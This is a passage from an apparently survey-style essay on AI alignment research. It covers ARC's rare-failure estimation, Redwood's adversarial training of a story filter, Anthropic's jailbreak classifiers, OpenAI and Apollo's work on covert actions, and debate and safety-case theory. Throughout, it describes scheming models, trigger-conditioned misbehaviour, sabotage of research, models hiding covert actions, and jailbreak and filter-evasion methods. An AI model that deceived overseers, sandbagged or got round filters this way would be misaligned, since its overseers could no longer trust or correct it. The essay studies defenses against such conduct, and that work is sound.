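The bound holds only if the prompts a model receives in use resemble those in the test. In his talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), ARC's Jacob Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testing this model on present-day prompts, however many, would not reveal the problem.

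An explanation could let a developer estimate the probability of a catastrophe without ever seeing one. Suppose that a model does something catastrophic only if three conditions hold inside the network, and each holds for one input in 10,000. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹². But if one unusual feature of a prompt brings about all three, the probability could be as high as one in 10,000. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how well the explanation describes the connections between the conditions.

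### Experiments on rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether any method can do better than random sampling when an event is too rare for sampling to find. They used three small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with one, two and four layers. The "failure" was a harmless event in which the model chose a particular token, or word fragment, as the most likely continuation. They drew the inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently.

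To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 2¹⁶ (65,536) times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have estimated zero.

They tried two families of methods. The first, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the target token more likely, then corrects for the change. If a successful input is a thousand times more common in the new distribution than in the original, it counts as a thousandth of a success. One version changes the probability of each input token separately. The other repeatedly changes an input one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

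The second family, activation extrapolation, can estimate an event's probability even when the event appears in none of the samples. Its main version records the network's internal activity just before the output and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then assumes that the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part, so n real samples give n² artificial ones. With 65,536 samples that makes about 4.3 billion, enough to detect an event with a probability of one in a billion. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

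If the true probability is p and a method estimates q, its penalty is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. Importance sampling did best, and both families of methods did better than naive sampling. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the eight distributions, and the other four gave the same overall result.

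The researchers were still interested in extrapolation. Importance sampling has to find an input that produces the event, which makes it at least as hard as adversarial training, where developers search for inputs that make a model fail and train on them. Both methods fail when nobody can find such an input, but extrapolation might still work if its assumption of independence holds. The experiment could not test this for very rare events because the true probabilities came from brute-force sampling, and an event with a probability of one in a billion turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

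*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies weaknesses in both families of methods. For the rarest targets, the search behind importance sampling often finds no successful input, so the estimate is zero. The assumption of independence mostly causes overestimates, because extreme values in a model's internal activity remain dependent even after a transformation removes their correlations. The paper proposes breaking a rare event into stages and multiplying their conditional probabilities. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, could be nine stages, each with a conditional probability of one in ten.

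### Competing with sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a narrower goal, which Neyman (2025) describes in *Competing with sampling* as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. The goal is based on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. In its full form, the conjecture is that for every architecture and every setting of the weights, some explanation allows an estimator to do at least as well as sampling. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* compares such an explanation to learning that the first digit of a combination lock is 8, which cuts the search by a factor of ten. The full form is a worst-case claim about networks, while a weaker form requires the estimator to match sampling only on average over randomly chosen weights.

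The estimator has to be mechanistic, a word ARC has not clearly defined. It is usually taken to mean that the estimator never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. ARC's example is estimating an average over all whole numbers up to 2³⁰, where a number counts as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose 1,000 of them are checked at random and the total is +60. Sampling gives an estimated average of 60/1,000 = 0.06. A mechanistic estimator starts from zero, because there is no apparent reason for either kind to dominate, and corrects only for the numbers checked. It gives 60/2³⁰, or about 0.00000006. This second estimate could be badly wrong if the checked numbers did reveal something about the others, but ARC claims that someone could then explain why they did and add that explanation to the estimator.

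ARC's strongest published result so far concerns networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate between multiplying by weights and applying a fixed non-linear function. Their algorithm starts with the known distribution of inputs, a bell curve, and calculates how each layer changes it, without running any input through the network. It tracks the mean, variance and covariances, and then higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the distribution has moved from a bell curve.

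For networks of width n and a fixed number of layers, they prove that the algorithm can reach an average error of ε in time proportional to n/ε², as long as ε² is no larger than about 1/n². Sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε². In experiments on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage also grew as the event became rarer, which ARC needs for catastrophic failures.

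Depth makes the problem harder. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows roughly as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of layers, n is the width and K is the highest order of cumulant that the algorithm tracks. With K = 3 and a width of 256, this is (1/64)³, or about four in a million, for four layers, and (1/2)³, or one in eight, for 128 layers. For trained networks, an explanation must also replace the assumption that the weights are random.

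ARC expects such explanations to exist because of the no-coincidence principle, the idea that a pattern too unlikely to arise by chance always has a reason. Eric Neyman, the ARC researcher who announced the sampling goal, turned it into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. Take such a circuit on 3n bits, and suppose that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs of that form, and each would have about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing such an output if the circuit behaved randomly. About 2ⁿ of them would then be expected to do so, and the chance that none would is roughly e^(−2ⁿ), which is tiny even for moderate n.

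The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice. For every circuit with the strange property, some advice makes the program accept, but for at least 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice does. This is a weaker requirement than a proof, because the program may wrongly accept a few circuits that lack the property. It is still a strong claim, because every circuit with the property must have a short explanation.

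Even if explanations exist, they may be hard to find. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an observer with realistic computing power can learn nothing from its code beyond what it does. If a network's weights could be scrambled in this way, a developer who analysed only the finished network could not find the explanation in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record structure as it appears. It concedes that it does not fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

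The Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* entry classifies the programme as worst-case and estimates that one to ten people work on it full-time. ARC hopes to apply its average-case methods to worst-case problems by using explanations to treat a highly unusual network as a typical member of some other family.

### Matolcsi's objection

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, set out his doubts in a series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, which ARC itself introduced to readers. One doubt is that ARC's method could miss scheming, in which a model behaves well for now because it has other aims. An explanation has limited capacity and can't cover every detail of a large network, so it has to concentrate on what accounts for the network's good performance in training. Scheming need not contribute to that performance. Matolcsi did not see how the method could ensure that its explanation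 covered scheming without using capacity on the countless other details that also don't affect performance.

Christiano gave a partial answer in a discussion of Christiano (2026), *Returning to ARC*. Asked how ARC's methods would treat a chess program that sometimes chose not to play well, he replied that the explanation of its wins would never contain the word "trying". But the program's effort is part of why it wins, so a correct explanation would have to include that effort, and the estimated chance of winning would drop in games where the effort was missing.

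The same reasoning applies to a scheming model. It performs well in training because it has decided to behave, so that decision is part of the explanation of its performance. This partly answers Matolcsi's point that scheming is irrelevant to performance. But a model that will behave only until 2032 acts the same on every training input as one that will always behave, and an explanation of its behavior on those inputs might include the decision to behave without the condition that would end it. ARC has not settled the matter with a demonstration on a trained network. In a 2026 comment under Matolcsi's post, someone who had returned to ARC claims that there are "much clearer answers" to most of his questions than in 2025. But in its own 2026 account, ARC acknowledges that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the idea is mostly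 on hold.

A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* complained more broadly of having seen only vague, associative arguments for heuristic explanations, which are the foundation of the whole plan. The results on random networks weaken this complaint, because ARC now has a case in which the approach provably beats sampling. Another critic argued under Christiano's post that whether an action serves someone's intentions depends on the person and the situation, so no analysis of the model's computation alone could reveal it. Christiano plans to ask about concrete events instead, such as the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. He accepts that handling a takeover no investigation would notice needs further philosophical work.

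### Christiano's two bets

Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director. He describes its plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that gradient descent could find explanations as it now finds networks. He gives the second bet less than an even chance, and puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers at about 10 per cent.

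Christiano does not expect the worst case to occur. He estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he regards ARC's work as a backup for that case. One commenter thought this estimate far too optimistic about existing methods, which he described as mostly ordinary RL. Christiano also writes that in 2016 he underrated scientific understanding of how models generalise, and that research on this, which is not what ARC does, should now be the large majority of alignment work.

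His forecasts have changed less than AI systems have. In 2021 he told Filan there was a 25 per cent chance that AI would make most human work much faster within 20 years, and a 50 per cent chance that it would within 40. He also guessed that humanity would lose 10 to 20 per cent of its potential, on average, to alignment failures. In 2026 he puts the probability of an AI takeover at about the same level as the probability that existing methods fail, which he estimates at 20 to 30 per cent. He has thus combined a moderate estimate of the danger with a worst-case standard for at least five years, which is hard to explain if people choose that standard because they think alignment is very difficult. Shlegeris's point about where effort matters most explains it better.

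ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. Its test cases include AlgZoo, a collection of tiny models trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. Christiano says explaining them would be a huge milestone. One commenter claims to have explained several of the models, including one with 432 parameters, but keeps the code private. ARC has started a public competition with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, to improve its estimates for random networks. If the programme is going to fail, Christiano sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

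## Redwood's adversarial training and the measurement of rare failures

ARC's researchers want to estimate the probability of failures that nobody has seen. Christiano also proposed a more direct experiment, which was to adversarially train an actual model until nobody could find another input that made it fail. A team at Redwood, the non-profit where Shlegeris works, took up the proposal and reported the results in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). They wanted a system that does its job well and never fails catastrophically while in use. They assumed that people can recognise a catastrophic output but can't check every output. A developer might pay people to examine tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not the hundreds of millions that a model produces afterwards.

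### A filter for stories

The test system writes fiction. A language model trained on fan fiction takes three sentences and generates a fourth. A smaller network, the filter, then uses all four to estimate the probability that the new sentence introduces an injury to a character. If the estimate is above a threshold, the filter rejects the sentence and the model generates another. A sentence that introduces an injury and passes the filter counts as a catastrophic failure. The team chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them.

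Ziegler and colleagues first trained a baseline filter on about 166,000 story snippets that contractors had labelled. They then ran three rounds of attacks and trained a new filter after each:

1. Contractors wrote snippets by hand in which someone was hurt but the filter's estimate was below 5 per cent. This gave about 1,500 new training examples.
2. The team used GPT-3 to paraphrase those snippets, kept the paraphrases that got past the filter, and had contractors label them. This gave about 12,500 more.
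3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the estimate and suggested replacements that would lower it. This gave about 4,900.

The researchers also set a very strict threshold. The finished filter rejected any sentence with an estimate above about 0.2 per cent, which included about a quarter of harmless snippets. Story quality hardly suffered, because the generator could simply propose another sentence. When contractors compared filtered and unfiltered sentences, they preferred the filtered ones about 49 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the filter's reliability to this threshold, and they don't know whether it would work as well on other tasks. A chat service, for example, could not refuse a quarter of its harmless requests.

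### Two measures of the same filter

To measure failures on ordinary text, the team sampled 100,033 new snippets without looking for injuries. Contractors labelled them and found injuries in 2,447. The team also timed how long contractors took to find a failure when they were searching for one.

| | Baseline filter | After three rounds of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious snippets missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
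| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The random test shows no improvement, but it was too small to reliably detect one. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.3 per cent. If adversarial training had halved the rate, the expected number of misses would have fallen from two to one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Measuring the improvement by random sampling would have required many times more labels.

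Contractors did need about twice as long to beat the final filter as the baseline, and the failures they found seemed less serious. One researcher rated ten successful attacks on each filter without knowing which filter they had beaten. The worst attack on the baseline implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst on the final filter implied only that a character's father had died earlier. Most of the attacks that beat the final filter also beat the earlier ones, so they probably exploited weaknesses that the training had not fixed.

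### Redwood's later judgement

A few months after the paper, Redwood Research published a much more critical assessment. The team had wanted a filter that, as far as they could tell, never let an injury through, and they wrote that they "fell well short of that target". Failures still turned up in random samples, and adversarial training had not made them rarer. After about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool, a member of the team produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The filter gave it a 0.10 per cent probability of injury, low enough to pass.

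Redwood blamed several of its own choices. It told contractors to push the filter's estimate as low as possible while keeping the sentence injurious, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the filter saw few blatant ones in training. The team updated the filter only once while contractors were using the tool, so they could repeat the same tricks. Redwood suspected that much of the measured gain came from the filter learning to recognise the style of these particular attacks. If so, the doubled search times are evidence about known attacks but only weak evidence about other inputs.

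The filter may also have been too small to learn from the attacks. In a follow-up test with an ordinary threshold of 50 per cent, it passed more than 99 per cent of a separate set of tool-written snippets, most of which contained injuries. A better version of the experiment might therefore have succeeded, so Redwood did not regard the project as a clean negative result either. Redwood also regretted that its first announcement had been too positive.

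The task itself also drew criticism, because the story filter fails whenever it doesn't understand that a sentence involves an injury. A larger model would understand more sentences, but its success would teach researchers little about alignment. Redwood was more worried about catastrophes that require skill, such as an AI breaking into the data centre that runs it and feeding false information to the operators. A system can avoid such an act by not attempting it, and Redwood called this one of its core reasons for optimism about alignment. Like Christiano, Redwood combined a very strict standard with a fairly hopeful view of the problem.

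### Classifiers against misuse

Anthropic has since built filters to stop people from using its Claude models to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set a narrower goal than Redwood's. They wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject. They argue that someone without expertise would need detailed and reliable answers to many questions in a row to build such a weapon, and could not check those answers. They therefore treat a single harmful answer as a fault, but not as the catastrophe that the system has to prevent.

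The developers begin with a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining school chemistry and forbids explaining how to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without the usual safety training writes example questions and answers for each category, and the developers add variety by translating and paraphrasing them. They then train two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the model's answer as it is generated and can stop it partway through.

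Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Some extracted harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The prototype also refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computation. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing use by 23.7 per cent. It blocked more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts held out of training, while the same model without classifiers refused 14 per cent. They evaluated this version automatically, so the system that people attacked for more than 3,000 hours is not the one with the small increase in refusals.

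According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak for the first generation of classifiers. More than 3,000 hours of earlier testing had found none, which was evidence of the classifiers' strength but not proof that none existed.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage successor. A linear probe on the chat model monitors every exchange with almost no extra computation. If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier examines the exchange and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, and the system marked 0.05 per cent of all traffic for refusal. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on this version. They found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack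 that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. No attack obtained answers to all eight with half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the new system, or 0.005 per thousand, about a quarter of the 0.019 per thousand that the same researchers measured for the previous generation. At the old rate, they would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and if the attempts were independent, they would have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The result therefore favours the new system, but it does not establish how much better it is.

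The numbers also depend on who does the searching. Ngo points out in *Defining alignment research* that red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately attack a model, finds only what the attacker is able to find. He still puts work on adversarial robustness in the worst-case column of his table. This is reasonable if the column describes the aim, though the evidence comes from a finite number of attempts by particular people, which can't cover every input.

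### Forecasting from a small test

Red-teaming measures how hard failures are to find. Jones and colleagues instead forecast how likely the worst query is to produce unwanted behaviour when a model moves from a small test to large-scale use. They start from each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behaviour. If the behaviour is one specific answer, researchers can calculate this chance from the model's own probabilities for each word fragment, even when the answer is far too unlikely to appear in a test.

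Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that for large n, −log Q(n) shrinks roughly as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n divides it by about the same factor.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁸, which estimates Q(100), and the highest is 10⁻⁴, which estimates Q(1,000). Because −log₁₀ Q fell from 8 to 4, the developer would forecast that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

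| Number of queries, n | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million | test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | about 1 in 3 | forecast |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no harmful answer. Yet if the trend continued, the worst of 100,000 queries would produce one about a tenth of the time. The actual method uses the ten highest test probabilities instead of two points. It converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries with higher scores.

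Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a test of 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, the figure was 72 per cent. About a third of the forecasts were too low, and an underestimate gives a developer false confidence. A simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve underestimated the true value 72 per cent of the time.

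The largest extrapolation in the experiments was a factor of about a thousand, much less than going from a test set to billions of queries. The researchers also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, although real attackers change their prompts in response to the model. The method also needs a gradual trend in the highest probabilities. If one prompt in a million always causes harm and the rest never do, the ten highest probabilities in a test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly all be zero, so there will be no trend to extrapolate.

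### Training against scheming

Redwood's contractors could recognise an injury once they saw it, but deception is harder for researchers to recognise. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. They counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

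OpenAI trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of written rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid covert action and strategic deception, and require the model to be open with people about its reasoning and to refer doubtful cases to them. The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which other researchers had built separately from the training environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. OpenAI says that rare but serious failures remained.

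If each opportunity carries an independent 13 per cent chance of a covert action, the probability of at least one is about 98 per cent after 30 opportunities. At 0.4 per cent, reaching that probability takes about 1,000 opportunities. The thirtyfold reduction therefore allows about thirty times as much use before a failure is nearly certain. That may be very valuable, especially if people use the extra time to improve the system, but it does not meet a worst-case standard. These environments were designed to provoke covert action, so the percentages are not failure rates in ordinary use.

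On a separate test of conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, deception fell much less, from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI warns that it measured the two results differently and does not fully understand why the second reduction was smaller. One possible factor is that the trained models more often noticed they were being tested. Training could also have taught a model to hide its covert actions better, which looks the same from the outside as stopping them. A larger sample would reduce the statistical uncertainty around 0.4 per cent but wouldn't distinguish between these explanations. That would take evidence of why the models behaved well, which OpenAI looked for in their written reasoning.

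### When the rate is enough

When nobody is searching for a failure, there is a good case for caring mainly about how often it occurs. Someone who uses Redwood's system to write stories isn't trying to get an injury past the filter. On the random test, the final filter accepted about 74,000 snippets, and two of them contained injuries, a rate of roughly one in 37,000. That user has little reason to care that a researcher with a special tool could write a much worse sentence in 40 minutes. Jones and colleagues similarly point out that methods that search for failures by optimisation can find ones too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss more common ones if they search in the wrong place. A developer who insists on removing every failure may spend time on inputs that no user will ever send.

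This argument is strongest when the harm from each failure is limited and ordinary use resembles the test. It is much weaker when something is optimising against the developer, whether a scheming model or a person looking for help with weapons. Once one person has found a universal jailbreak, others can copy it, so the time needed to find an attack is more informative than the failure rate on ordinary traffic.

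Researchers at Anthropic have used both approaches at nearly the same time. Six people, including Mrinank Sharma, Ethan Perez and Jan Leike, co-wrote both the first classifier paper and the forecasting paper, which appeared about a month apart in early 2025. For the classifiers, they paid people to search for the worst attack they could find, and for the forecasts, they sampled queries that did not adapt to the model. They seem to have chosen their standard according to the threat they were studying, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that worst-case and average-case researchers mostly form separate camps.

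## Debate theory and Safeguarded AI: proofs about systems that contain current models

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every case, as long as its assumptions hold in the world. Researchers in two programmes look for such proofs about systems that rely on neural networks like today's. Debate researchers design contests between AI systems and try to prove that honesty wins them. Researchers on guaranteed safe AI pair a system with a formal model of its environment and a program that checks its actions. Neither programme is foundational, despite the mathematics, because neither needs a new theory of agents.

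### The debate game

Training a model on human feedback requires people who can recognise a good answer. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose a way to train models on questions whose answers people can't judge directly. Two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. After training, the developer can ask for answers without running the debate.

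In their example, two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where a judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which the judge prefers. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to settle one small point instead of weighing everything that anyone could say about the two places. If both agents play well, a single line of argument is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments, much as an amateur can tell which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play.

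The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical matter for each setting, but they also offer an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. What the judge can find out then depends on the help it gets:

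- A judge that works alone can answer the questions in the class P.
- A judge that checks an answer someone else has found can handle the class NP. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check even if it was hard to fill in.
- If Bob may reply once to Alice, she wins only if she has a statement that no reply can defeat. This gives a larger class, called Σ₂P.
- If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

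Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a huge computation. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the upper half. Alice puts one prime in 8 to 11 and two in 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the last group. After two more steps she is defending a claim about a single number, either that 14 is prime or that 15 is, which the judge can check. The debate takes four steps for 16 numbers and would take 100 for 2¹⁰⁰.

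Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels, and two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. The agents could not lie about the pixels, however, and much of the later theory concerns debaters who can make false statements that are hard to check.

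### The cost of honesty

Bob can win the argument about primes only if he knows which half of the range contains the false count. For numbers up to 2²⁰⁰, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far more than any computer could perform. Their theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming both debaters have unlimited computing power. With real models, a liar might win because the honest debater lacks the computing power to find the refutation.

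*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the honest side to win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. In its simplest protocol, Alice writes out the whole computation step by step, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation takes T steps, an honest debater needs roughly T log T, and the number of human judgements does not depend on T. The protocol also uses cross-examination, in which the judge or a debater questions separate copies of a model that cannot coordinate their answers.

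Human judgement makes this harder, because nobody can write it down as code. Some of the best-known theorems about checking a powerful computer's work fail when the computation includes questions to a black box, so the researchers make two systems compete instead of checking one. People also disagree, so the 2023 paper treats a judgement as a probability. In one example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to decide whether a certain study has a clear flaw. Alice estimates that three-quarters of people would say it does. If Bob objects, the developer asks a group of human raters, and Alice wins if the share who say the study has a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

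Small errors in such estimates can add up. Suppose a conclusion is true only if 1,000 separate judgements all come out "yes". If each judgement is certain, so is the conclusion, but if each has a probability of 0.999, the probability of the conclusion falls to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The theorem therefore covers only computations whose result changes by a limited amount when every judgement changes slightly. A number K measures this sensitivity, and the number of human judgements needed grows with K².

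The number of judgements is constant but large. With K = 1, the protocol as published requires 192 × 150² × ln 100 samples of the disputed judgement, or about 20 million. Constants in proofs of this kind are often far larger than necessary, and the researchers also used the proof-checking program Lean to check a version of the theorem with different constants. Still, a developer would need a version that requires far fewer samples before using the protocol.

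The protocol also works only when Alice can write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. For a large piece of software, she would have to document every part so thoroughly that the documentation answered any plausible criticism. A model may know something from long experience but be unable to turn it into such an argument.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Debaters could save this work by going back to the earlier approach, in which Alice splits a claim into parts and Bob picks one to attack. But that approach has the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it had turned up in experiments with debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain it with an example from cryptography. A standard test quickly shows that the product of two enormous primes is not itself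 prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains none. Both debaters know that one of the claims about the ranges is false, but Bob can't tell which one to attack. Christiano's iterated amplification, which also splits questions into parts, has the same problem.

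In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to state sensible odds:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims. Alice gains if these imply a different probability for the claim from the one he gave before, and she predicted the direction of the difference. She loses if she got the direction wrong.
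4. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it. In the last round, the human judge's answer takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

Suppose Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and as far as either debater can tell, the smaller prime is equally likely to be in any of them. Bob says that the number is not prime, that exactly one range contains a factor, and that each range has a 90 per cent chance of containing none. These claims are consistent. Whichever range Alice picks probably contains no factor, so Bob is wrong by only ten percentage points. If she splits that range into ten again, he can say 99 per cent for each part and be wrong by only one point, so Alice gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

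The main theorem has two parts, which involve the number of rounds, d, and a measure of the argument's sensitivity, ρ. If an honest Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable enough, she can earn an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. If Alice is not always honest, there is a Bob who can hold her average payoff to

P(Alice is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small number that Bob can reduce by computing more. A developer could therefore read Alice's reliability off her payoff. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, an always honest Alice earns at least 1/64, or about 0.0156. If she earns 0.0150 against such a Bob and η is 0.0003, she must be right at least (0.0150 − 0.0003) × 64, or 94 per cent, of the time.

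That calculation requires a very good Bob, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to train one. The proof constructs him by a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, and the paper acknowledges that nobody could run it. The proof shows that he exists and limits his size, but the limit includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. For ten subclaims this is about a billion, so the method suits arguments with only a few parts at each level.

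Stability restricts which arguments an honest Alice can use. Suppose that 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Changing the majority means overturning at least ten of the 40. If those ten are chosen at random, each supporting study has a one-in-four chance of being overturned, while the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. Now suppose a proof needs all of its 100 steps. If one step, chosen at random, is wrong, each step has only a 1 per cent chance of being the wrong one, but the conclusion certainly fails, so ρ is 100. Bob can defeat a correct but fragile argument like this by casting a little doubt on every part. The protocol then rejects Alice's argument, which makes the protocol less useful but does not let a false claim through. The researchers suggest that debaters might use machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate only questions of evidence.

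A safety argument that rests on a proof depends on how carefully the proof is checked. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the co-authors found and corrected the mistake.

### AISI's safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, sets out what a developer would have to show besides the theorem. It sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system here is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. Developers send a question to a datacentre with no outside connection, where the agent works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger Buhl,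 Pfau and colleagues consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

They call their central argument an *asymptotic guarantee*, which is an argument that high performance in training implies that the system is approximately aligned. It concerns the point that training approaches if it goes well, so it needs evidence that training has come close to that point. The safety case makes four claims:

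1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. Because training continues while the agent is in use, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The theorem mainly supports the second claim, and helps with the first by showing that good players of a feasible size exist. The rest of the support has to come from experiments, monitoring and an analysis of what the agent could do. For example, if the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session and ε is 1 per cent, about ten actions are bad. If the errors are independent, sabotage that takes 50 bad actions is practically impossible, but if it takes only five, the chance of at least that many is about 97 per cent. A theorem about debate cannot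 establish how many bad actions sabotage takes. An average error rate over many sessions is also not enough, because a 1 per cent average would allow one session in a hundred to consist entirely of bad actions.

Buhl and colleagues assume, as AI control researchers do, that every remaining error does as much harm as a fully hostile system could cause, but they take no position on how likely misalignment is. They chose this cautious assumption because a developer needs to defend the safety of a particular system, so it is poor evidence of how dangerous they expect AI to be.

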